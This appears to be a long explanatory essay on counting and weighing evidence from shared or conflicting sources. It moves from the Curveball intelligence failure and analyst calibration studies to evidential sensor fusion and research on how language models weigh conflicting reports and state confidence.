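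Counting Curveball's reports as a single source would not have prevented the error, because he was making his story up. Analysts trusted him partly because the story was detailed and technically plausible, and partly because it fitted what they already believed about Iraq. The second reason counts their prior beliefs twice, since those beliefs made him look reliable and his story then seemed to confirm them. The estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically possible, but a general reader would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

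After the invasion of Iraq, Curveball helped to confirm his own story. In May 2003, the CIA described two captured trailers as probable biological weapons plants, and he picked out components in photographs that he said resembled the ones he had described. The trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. In 2004, the CIA declared his reporting fabricated.

Britain also relied on a single source, supplied by a foreign service, for its reports of mobile laboratories. For two years its analysts noted that nobody had corroborated him. Then a new informant described mobile fermentation equipment, supposedly for making animal feed, and was suspicious of its purpose but didn't connect it with biological warfare. The government's public dossier of September 2002 nevertheless said that recent intelligence "confirms" the mobile facilities. Lord Butler's official review concluded that some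 human reports had been given "greater weight" than "they could reasonably bear", according to an article in a CIA journal.

Intelligence services in different countries also shared reports without naming the people behind them. The WMD Commission gives this as one reason Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

### Do people notice that sources share an origin?

Experiments suggest that the analysts' mistake is common. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent reading. Some participants saw all four readings. Others saw A's reading and three messages, each averaging A's reading with a different computer's. They knew how the messages were made, so they could recover each hidden reading by doubling the message and subtracting A's reading.

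Many participants averaged the four numbers they saw. This gives A's reading 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, and the result is only as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent readings. Participants ranged from ignoring the overlap to correcting almost fully for it. The main difficulty was noticing the problem, since most had the arithmetic skills they needed and their estimates improved greatly when their attention was drawn to the underlying readings.

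In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had participants read articles that mostly agreed on a question, such as whether Japan's economy would improve. Participants were about equally confident in the majority view whether the articles cited separate primary sources or all cited the same one. This held even when they had just said that separate sources were more convincing.

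Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) qualified that result in a later series of experiments. They found the illusion when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. When they stressed that the sources were independent, people were better at telling real agreement from false. Some of the original effect may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about whether the "separate" sources were separate. The participants were not intelligence analysts, so the results don't show how large the error is among professionals. The results do suggest that a clear statement of where reports came from would help, and the analysts of 2002 often lacked one.

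### Contradictions that changed nothing

Analysts also had evidence against Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set the images aside, or suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002, a foreign service that also received his reports said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still thought much of his information was true. In December, a CIA operations officer argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the site, not that he knew of weapons work there. The analyst who defended him apparently won the argument.

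Analysts reasonably suspected deception, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and they didn't want to underestimate it again. But they misapplied that suspicion. A CIA memorandum said that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile units were well hidden. A search is certain to fail if there is nothing to find, so a failed search can never make the units more likely to exist. At best, it leaves the odds almost unchanged. If ten separate searches each had a 10% chance of finding real units, ten failures should have cut the odds to about a third of their original value.

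The WMD Commission criticized analysts because they had come to require evidence to disprove their original hypothesis. It did not think the hypothesis was unreasonable, and it found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments.

### Judgments built on judgments

The Commission used the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. In the estimate, analysts judged that Iraq might have up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, a figure based largely on Iraq's production capacity and gaps in its accounts. They also concluded that Iraq had produced much of this in the past year, because satellite images showed lorries moving material at ammunition depots. That conclusion depended on an earlier judgment, later proved wrong, that the material was chemical weapons.

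The apparent rise in activity at suspected Iraqi weapons sites was partly due to increased surveillance. The US more than doubled its satellite coverage of the sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts didn't know how much coverage had grown, so they mistook an increase in images of activity for an increase in activity.

Layers can also connect assessments of separate subjects. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Both the chemical and biological assessments therefore depended on Curveball, but a reader could easily have taken them for separate evidence.

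Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of three judgments, each with an 80% chance of being right if the one before it is right. The whole chain has a 51% chance of being right, but an analyst who treats the first two judgments as settled will state 80%.

Agreement between agencies can also be misleading when each finds the other's evidence unconvincing. The CIA and the DIA concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they would not have done so without its purchases of aluminium tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy thought that the tubes were not for enrichment but that Iraq's other purchases were enough to show a nuclear programme. The estimate reported that "most agencies" agreed. Yet if each side was right about the evidence it found unconvincing, neither the tubes nor the other purchases supported the conclusion. A system that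 combines only the agencies' conclusions can't detect this problem.

### Grades for sources and words for probability

An older safeguard is to grade the source and the information separately. NATO countries use a scale, often called the Admiralty code, that grades sources from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and information from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that the analyst can't judge. Analysts should be able to assign the two grades independently, since even a reliable source can pass on a false rumour.

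In practice, the two grades tend to match. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied US Army reports in 1968 and found that most had matching grades, such as A1 or B2. In two small experiments with about fifty professionals in total, David Mandel and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to estimate the chance that information was accurate from its pair of grades. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each analyst was when judging the same pair again. So the system works least well for a reliable source with an improbable story, which is where separate grades should be most useful.

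Grading doesn't prevent double counting either. Information gets the highest grade when other sources confirm it, so a doubtful report can be graded "confirmed" if nobody notices that a second report just repeats it.

US agencies also have rules for expressing uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It gives two sets of terms for likelihood:

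| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, three independent reports make it "almost certain" that the building is a military site, while three copies of one report put the probability on the border between "likely" and "very likely".

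The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence in the basis for a judgment, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. These rules address several of the failures of 2002, though the directive doesn't specify how much several reports from one source should raise a probability.

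The distinction between likelihood and confidence has proved hard to apply. A National Intelligence University paper, written around 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), says that agencies defined confidence levels differently and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". It also points out that the same factors affect both measures. For example, it says that judging an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment is nonsensical.

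An analyst who suspects that the building's three reports are copies might write "almost certain" and add "low confidence". But the risk of double counting should lower the probability itself. Otherwise, a reader or program that acts on the probability will still use 98.5%.

### Are intelligence analysts overconfident?

The Iraq estimate is a single case chosen because it went wrong, so it can't show how well calibrated analysts usually are. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and experts later checked each one against what had happened.

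The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their AUC was 0.94. Their Brier score of 0.074 equals calibration error (0.016) minus resolution (0.182) plus uncertainty (0.240). Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. On average, the probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%, and the gap was larger for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think a professional habit of caution explains this. In the magazine Policy Options, they add a simpler reason, that people who are usually right have little room to be overconfident.

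A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 further forecasts expressed in words such as "likely", of which 2,013 could be scored. The scored forecasts were also well calibrated but underconfident, and easy topics didn't seem to explain the good results.

This record is strong evidence that analysts aren't always overconfident, but it covers a particular kind of question. The first study's forecasts came from a division that covers the Middle East and concerned events over roughly the next year, such as whether a country would start a war within six months. The main results left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to score clearly, although including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. The study didn't examine how many sources each forecast relied on or whether those sources shared an origin,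 so it provides little evidence about how well analysts judge a hidden fact, such as a building's purpose, from a few human reports.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite in a much larger survey, which collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Nearly all (96%) would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. They were especially likely to believe claims that turned out to be false. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly.

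The two results may differ because the officials answered surveys from intuition, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by a specialist unit. The type of question is a less likely explanation, since Friedman found similar biases for current facts and future events. He also reviews smaller studies of US intelligence, which had mixed results. Among 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation, the early ones were quite overconfident and later ones were better. Another set of 99 forecasts was overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

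No single correction will therefore suit all analysts. Mandel and Barnes found that multiplying the log-odds of the Canadian forecasts by 2.2 cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. This adjustment, called extremising, turns a 75% forecast into 92%, for example. They chose the factor using the same forecasts they tested it on, so the gain on new ones could be smaller. The same correction would have worsened the overconfidence of Friedman's officials and of the Iraq estimate.

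### Does a structured method improve the judgment?

Many agencies teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that the CIA officer Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and the evidence in a table, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This could have helped in 2002, when analysts gave little thought to the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But if three copies of one report fill three rows, the method counts that report three times.

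In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with fifty British intelligence analysts. One group had recently been trained in the method and used it to estimate probabilities in a problem with a known correct answer. The other group was untrained and could use any approach. The trained group better judged which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with each other.

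Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied analysts' written reasoning on a similar task in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. Trained analysts didn't follow all the steps of the method. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have increased errors and inconsistency. Both studies were small and used artificial problems, so they don't rule out benefits in long investigations, where the main risk is overlooking a hypothesis.

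A statistical correction worked much better in the 2018 study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing hypotheses added up to 100%, then averaged the results across analysts. The two steps together reduced the average error by 61%. But all the analysts had accurate information, so the result doesn't show that averaging helps when every analyst has read the same fabricated report.

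## Do neural networks that combine sensors know when the sensors disagree?

An analyst who reads two contradictory reports can see that they conflict, but a neural network that combines a photograph, a radar image and a written report may output only one answer and one confidence score. Where the network merges its inputs largely determines whether that score reflects any disagreement between them.

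### Where the confidence comes from

Early fusion joins the inputs first, for example by adding a radar image to a photograph as an extra colour channel, and one network then processes the result. Intermediate fusion uses a separate network to turn each input into features, a list of numbers that describes its content, and later layers combine the features. Late fusion gives each input its own classifier and combines the classifiers' answers with a rule such as averaging.

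The boundaries between types of fusion are loose. For example, cross-modal attention relates words in a text to parts of an image. *Adaptive Evidential Fusion for Hateful Meme Classification* (Fatimi et al., 2026) classifies it as early fusion, but it could equally count as intermediate.

With early and intermediate fusion, the confidence usually comes from a final softmax. The network gives each answer a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3 for "military" and 0 for "ordinary" become 95% and 5%. Suppose, as a simplification, that the "military" score is the sum of the inputs' contributions. If the photograph adds 5 and the radar image subtracts 2, the output is the same 95% as when each adds 1.5, so the score doesn't show whether the inputs agreed.

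A neural network that combines sensors can learn from its training data that two sensors tend to fail together, for example in fog, and give their agreement less weight. A fixed late-fusion rule can't learn this, but late fusion keeps each sensor's separate answer, so a program can compare them.

### Removing an input can raise confidence

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, tested classifiers by removing one input at a time. They reasoned that a classifier should never become more confident when it has less information. But two classifiers that can handle missing inputs became more confident in 2.8% to 44.4% of cases, depending on the classifier and dataset. The classifiers relied too heavily on one input for some samples and on a different input for others, so reweighting the inputs the same way for every sample would not have solved the problem.

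To address this, they penalized the model during training whenever its confidence rose after an input was removed. The penalty cut the highest rate of such cases from 44.4% to 29.0%. On a bird-recognition dataset, it also raised accuracy from 71% to 81% when one input contained heavy artificial noise, although results varied widely between runs.

Their principle that removing an input should not raise confidence holds on average, but not when inputs contradict each other. Two independent reports about the building, each 80% reliable, contradict each other 32% of the time. Confidence should then be 50%, and removing either report should raise it to 80%. A perfectly calibrated system would therefore violate the principle in 32% of cases, so a high rate of violations doesn't prove that a classifier is miscalibrated. Penalizing every such rise in confidence could even train a network to underreact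 to contradictions. The tests also relied on missing inputs and random noise rather than a working sensor that strongly supports the wrong answer.

*When one modality sabotages the others* (2025) defines "modality sabotage" as a confident error from one input that overrides the rest. Its method produces a separate answer and self-assessment for each input, then records which inputs supported the correct answer and which led to a wrong combined answer. In its case study on emotion-recognition benchmarks, the errors came from the models' own readings of the inputs.

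### Evidence counts

Evidential deep learning tries to make a network output how much evidence it has along with its answer. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to each input separately. It replaces the softmax with a function that turns negative scores into zeros, and treats the results as evidence counts, one for each possible answer.

Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. With two answers, it is a curve over all the values that the probability of "military" could take. Larger counts make the curve narrower. If n is the number of possible answers, then

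belief in an answer = its count / (total count + n)

uncertainty = n / (total count + n)

probability of an answer = (its count + 1) / (total count + n)

Suppose the network for the photograph gives a count of 8 to "military" and 0 to "ordinary". Its belief in "military" is 0.8, its uncertainty is 0.2, and the probability of "military" is 0.9. Counts of 0 and 0 give an uncertainty of 1 and a probability of 0.5. Counts of 50 and 50 also give a probability of 0.5, but an uncertainty of only 0.02. The uncertainty therefore depends on how much evidence there is, not on how evenly it is divided.

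Training rewards evidence for the correct answer and pushes the counts for wrong answers towards zero. A count of 8 is the network's output and doesn't mean that the network was trained on eight similar buildings.

### How the counts combine

Han and colleagues treat the beliefs and the uncertainty as masses and merge them with a reduced form of Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses, discards the products that combine contradictory answers, and rescales the rest. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) explains that the full rule can involve a mass for every set of answers. With ten answers, that is about a thousand masses, while the reduced rule needs eleven, one for each answer and one for the uncertainty.

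If the photograph and the radar image both give 8 to "military", there is no conflict. The combined uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.98. If the radar image gives 8 to "ordinary" instead, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the combined uncertainty is 0.04 / (1 − 0.64) = 0.11. The probability correctly falls to 0.5, but the uncertainty is still lower than either sensor's 0.2. Anyone using uncertainty as a warning would therefore trust the contradictory pair more than one sensor alone.

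The same thing happens with any numbers. Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild*, writes the rule in terms of counts:

combined count = e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/n

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two inputs' counts for the same answer. The combined count is never lower than their sum, so total evidence can only grow and uncertainty can only shrink, even when the inputs disagree. The last term also makes double counting worse. If both networks analyse the same photograph, counts of 8 and 8 become 48.

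*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) says that this approach is limited because it assumes the inputs are consistent. Two simpler rules that Liu lists are to add the counts or average them. Another option is to move part of the conflict into the uncertainty, as Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, do for passages of text. They move 60% of it, while Yager's rule moves all of it. The table applies each rule to the two sensors:

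| Rule | Probability if both favour "military" | Uncertainty if they agree | Uncertainty if they contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Adding the counts | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Averaging the counts | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Moving 60% of the conflict into the uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Adding and averaging give the same uncertainty in both situations, so neither shows when the sensors disagree. In *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2025) also argue that these rules understate uncertainty when inputs conflict. Their method discounts inputs that conflict with the others, and the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result.

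If the two networks analyse the same photograph, only averaging keeps the probability at 0.90. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), which concerns robots working with people, uses a provenance record to avoid counting shared evidence twice. Only a source with no recorded link to the others can increase the total evidence, and an exact duplicate leaves it unchanged. Like the cautious rule, this method can lose new information from a second analysis of the same photograph.

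### What does the uncertainty measure?

Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge should shrink as a network sees more training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that several common training methods instead aim for a target that doesn't depend on the amount of data. For the usual Dirichlet version, their formula simplifies to

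target count for an answer = ν × true probability of that answer

where ν is a constant that depends on how strongly the designers penalise confident outputs. The counts therefore add up to ν for every input. If ν is 100, a building with a 90% chance of being a military site should get 90 and 10, and one with even chances should get 50 and 50. The uncertainty is 0.02 for both, whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million.

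Real networks only approximate this target. The formula also doesn't exactly fit Han and colleagues' method, because their penalty applies only to evidence for wrong answers.

Shen and colleagues accept that evidential methods often do well in practice, but they think this is because the networks mainly detect inputs that are unlike the training data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), which also examines the approach critically, notes that many researchers consider it state of the art for this kind of detection. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but such detection doesn't help much when sensors disagree, because a clear photograph and a clear radar image can each resemble the training data and still contradict each other.

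Shen and colleagues' remedy is to measure how much predictions vary between networks trained on random resamples of the data, then train an evidential network to reproduce that variation. This improved the results in their tests, but it requires more computation, and one of the main attractions of evidential networks was that they avoided this.

### Conflicting passages of text

Researchers have since applied evidence counts to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents from a search. *ERA* (2026) combines these counts with a measure of "belief conflict". Hossain and colleagues' EvidentialRAG uses a small language model to read five passages and assign counts to the candidate answers. A prompt produces these counts, so Shen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them, but nothing guarantees that their scale is meaningful.

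The system merges the passages one at a time. For two passages with uncertainties u₁ and u₂ and a conflict of K,

uncertainty = u₁u₂ + 0.6K

The system answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is 0.65 or higher. Two passages with the sensors' contradictory counts give an uncertainty of 0.42, so the system tells the user about the disagreement. Dempster's rule would give 0.11, and the system would answer directly even though the evidence is tied.

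Hossain and colleagues tested the system on deliberately unreliable or contradictory material from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark. With Dempster's rule, 45.6% of responses contained a claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The new rule reduced this to 34.8% and narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.5 to 12.2 percentage points. Yager's rule worked about as well, with such claims in 35.2% of responses. On MuSiQue, a benchmark without planted contradictions, the system lost little accuracy and declined to answer only 5.2% of questions.

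Some of the results are hard to explain. Setting the 0.6 to zero leaves less uncertainty than Dempster's rule, so it should lead to more unsupported claims, but it led to fewer (42.1%). Raising both thresholds makes the system answer more readily, yet going from the lowest pair to the highest reduced unsupported claims from 38.2% to 32.1%. The fusion rule may therefore not account for all of the improvement. The experiments also used Llama 3 models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

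As with Yager's rule, the order of the passages can matter. Suppose two passages each give 8 to one answer and a third gives 8 to another. If the third passage is processed last, the final uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports the disagreement. If it is processed first or second, the uncertainty is 0.22 and the system answers directly. Whether the user learns of the disagreement therefore depends on how the search software ranked the passages.

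Moving conflict into the uncertainty also makes a contradiction look like a lack of evidence, when the right response may be to check the sources rather than search further. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore calculates conflict and ignorance separately, using the features just before a model's output. But earlier layers have already mixed the image and the text by then, so a high conflict score doesn't necessarily mean that the two disagreed.

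### When should a dissenting source win?

A system that detects a disagreement still has to choose an answer. In *Burden of proof*, published in Information Fusion, Zhou and Lu examined image recognition in which a second source can challenge the main recogniser's answer. Shao and colleagues report that accepting every challenge replaced a correct answer in 18% to 46% of conflicts, defined as cases where the two predictions differed for any reason.

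Those figures don't show whether accepting challenges improves accuracy overall, because some challenges correct mistakes. Zhou and Lu therefore count rescues and harms separately. At the 46% end, the challenger can be right in at most 54% of conflicts, so the net gain is at most 8 correct answers per hundred conflicts. At the 18% end, the net gain could be as high as 64. Either gain could be much smaller, because both predictions may be wrong.

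The balance changes if one harm outweighs one rescue. Even at the favourable end, the challenger is right in at most 82% of conflicts. If the main recogniser called the building ordinary and a challenger with that record called it military, the challenger's answer would not be reliable enough to meet the 95% threshold for acting.

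## How do language models weigh sources that conflict?

A sensor network has to learn from training data how reliable each input is, but the text given to a language model may state how often a source has been right before. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether 13 models use this information.

Researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is or who holds a permission. In the main test, one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The model chose which of two answers to support. The researchers then swapped the two track records, changed nothing else, and measured how far the model's choices shifted in percentage points. In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better record.

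These scenarios don't establish which source is right, so the effect measures influence rather than accuracy. Bayes' rule still gives a benchmark. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, no better than a coin toss. The other source has a ratio of 7, which makes its answer 88% likely, or about 80% after allowing for its short record. Unless something else in the scenario outweighs this, swapping the records should reverse the choice every time, an effect of 100 points.

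The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last three columns are effects in percentage points.

| Model | Named the better source | Noticed when records were equal | Swapping the records | Separate instead of shared evidence | Order of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 2% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
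| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 44% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 41% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 99% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All six models could almost always name the more reliable source, but when the records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that identifying a relevant fact and letting it affect a judgment are separate abilities. In the scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B correctly named the more reliable source, its effect was still 0.7 points.

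The recognition test is easier than it looks, though. Qwen3.5-27B never identified when two sources had equal records, and the two models that reliably did, Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol, also had the largest swap effects. Some of the gap between identifying the better record and using it may therefore come from reading the records shallowly. The Qwen models also ran with extended reasoning off, while the commercial models used their providers' settings.

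The order column shows how much a report's position mattered, with negative numbers meaning that models favoured the last report. Qwen3.5-27B chose a report's answer 43.7 points more often when the report came last than when it came first, a far larger effect than that of a better track record. InternVL3.5-14B instead favoured the first report, by 39.4 points. Neither preference is defensible, because the researchers varied a report's position separately from the time of the event it described. GPT-6 Sol ignored position and responded almost entirely to the time of the event (99.8 points), which is sensible when the question is about the present.

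Whether sources were independent had a large effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It had little effect on GPT-6 Sol in this test, but an effect of 42.3 points in a simpler one, where two messengers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones. A single number therefore doesn't describe how a model treats shared evidence.

### Can a better prompt help?

Zhang and colleagues also added text to the prompts of three Qwen models. Restating the sources, their records and the times of events in plain prose raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured record added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence after that record raised the effects to 64.4 and 65.0 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points, although the rule made the model more sensitive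 to whether reports shared an origin.

Restating the facts cut Qwen3.5-27B's order effect from 41.8 to 6.6 points, but irrelevant text of similar length also cut it to 16.0, so part of the improvement did not come from better information. In Qwen3.5-9B, every kind of added text increased the order effect. A prompt that reduces the effect in one model therefore needs retesting on other models.

### How a report shifts the model's own answer

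A model usually leans towards some answer before it reads a report, so every report can conflict with the model itself as well as with other sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe what happens next with a formula. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y before the report arrives, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then

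p(y) ∝ q(y)ʷ × exp(φ(y))

The weight w controls how much of its earlier view the model keeps. The term φ is the push from the report, and it is zero for every answer except the one the report proposes. For the proposed answer against any other, the formula becomes

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + φ

Bayes' rule adds the new evidence to the earlier log-odds, which therefore have a weight w of 1. A model gives its earlier view too much weight if w is above 1 and too little if w is below 1.

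Kawada and Kellis measured the weight w by showing models many different wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem and comparing the models' probabilities before and after. In all nine models they tested this way, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model discarded much of what it had already worked out.

Suppose a model puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the building is "ordinary", based on a photograph. An informant who is right 80% of the time then says "military", which has a likelihood ratio of 4. Under Bayes' rule, "ordinary" is still ahead by 2.25 to 1, so the probability of "military" is 31%. But if the model gives the earlier odds a weight of 0.4 because they came first, they shrink to 2.4 to 1, and the informant's report makes "military" 62% likely even though it is weaker evidence than the photograph.

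The formula also predicts an order effect. If the odds start even and two equally good reports contradict each other, the probability should end at 50%. With a weight of 0.4, the formula instead gives 70% to whichever answer came last. Later messages did count for more in the experiments, though by less than the formula predicts. Showing a model one answer also changed the probabilities of nearby answers, which is another way the formula is only approximate.

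The answer's apparent source also mattered. Models gave their earlier view a weight of 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the answer, but only 0.00 to 0.44 when the answer appeared as a software tool's output. Users persuaded models more often by writing "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Anyone can type those words, so the extra trust rests on an unchecked claim about where the answer came from.

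### Why a shared error does the most harm

The formula implies that a wrong report is most persuasive when it gives an answer the model already finds likely. Kawada and Kellis tested this by finding each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and presenting it as outside evidence. For comparison, they presented other wrong answers that were about as far from the truth. All nine models accepted their own most common wrong answer more often than the comparison answers, by 6 to 59 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own 65% of the time and the comparison answers 6% of the time.

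Two sources with the same error rate can therefore mislead a model to very different degrees. If a source is wrong on 100 of 1,000 problems, Gemma-4-31B adopts about 65 of those errors when they are ones it tends to make itself, and about six when they are not.

A model can reasonably need less evidence to accept a plausible answer, since Bayes' rule also starts from what seems likely. But if a source is known to make a particular error often, its report of that answer is weak evidence, because the source would often give that answer even if it were false. The harm comes when a model doesn't allow for this and treats a mistake it shares with the source as independent confirmation. Tests that give a model random wrong answers will miss this problem.

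#### Answers the model had already rejected

A model could protect itself from false information by checking it, but models sometimes adopt answers that they reject when asked only to check them. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles that ask for a set of true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, where solutions are easy to check but hard to find. When asked only to check invalid solutions, with room to write out their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them and the twelfth rejected 73%. When the same solutions appeared as suggestions in a request to solve the puzzle, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the invalid solutions, although it had rejected all of them when checking.

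In physics and molecular biology tasks, the rate ranged from 42% to 99% and exceeded 80% in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task.

The models had not repeated the check, and because the two requests were separate, they were contradicting a verdict they could not see. In the science tasks, ten of the twelve models typically wrote at most 33 tokens (word fragments) of working, though they were allowed 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted 45% of the wrong answers when its working was short and 21% when it was long. The models were all openly available and had at most 70 billion parameters. Stronger models that reason at length by default may check more often. Still, a system's ability to spot a bad report when asked is poor evidence that it will do so unasked.

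### How overconfident are language models?

Following the wrong source does less harm if the model reports low confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025 how likely their answers were to be right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average hides a strong effect of difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close enough. Official life tables supplied the true probability:

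| Required accuracy of the guess | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence changed in the right direction, but by too little. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. On this task, average confidence was much closer to average accuracy for reasoning models (53.5% and 54.2%) than for the other models (66.5% and 52.8%).

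Newer models can still be badly overconfident on problems near the limit of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas estimating 10% every time would have scored a better 0.09. The test included only conjectures with estimates of at least 50%, so it doesn't show how accurate the model's lower estimates are.

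*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, found that models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often than that. GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence in that range for almost every answer, while Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. The share of wrong answers given with high confidence varied with the scoring method, but such answers were common under every method the auditors tried.

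### Does confidence fall when documents disagree?

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested how six small open-weight models weigh conflicting sources. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. They measured confidence as the output probability of the model's chosen answer, not a confidence level stated in words. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

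| Documents shown | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 5.7 |
| Wrong only | 42.5% | 45.6 |
| Correct, then wrong | 82.5% | 8.4 |
| Wrong, then correct | 71.4% | 16.8 |

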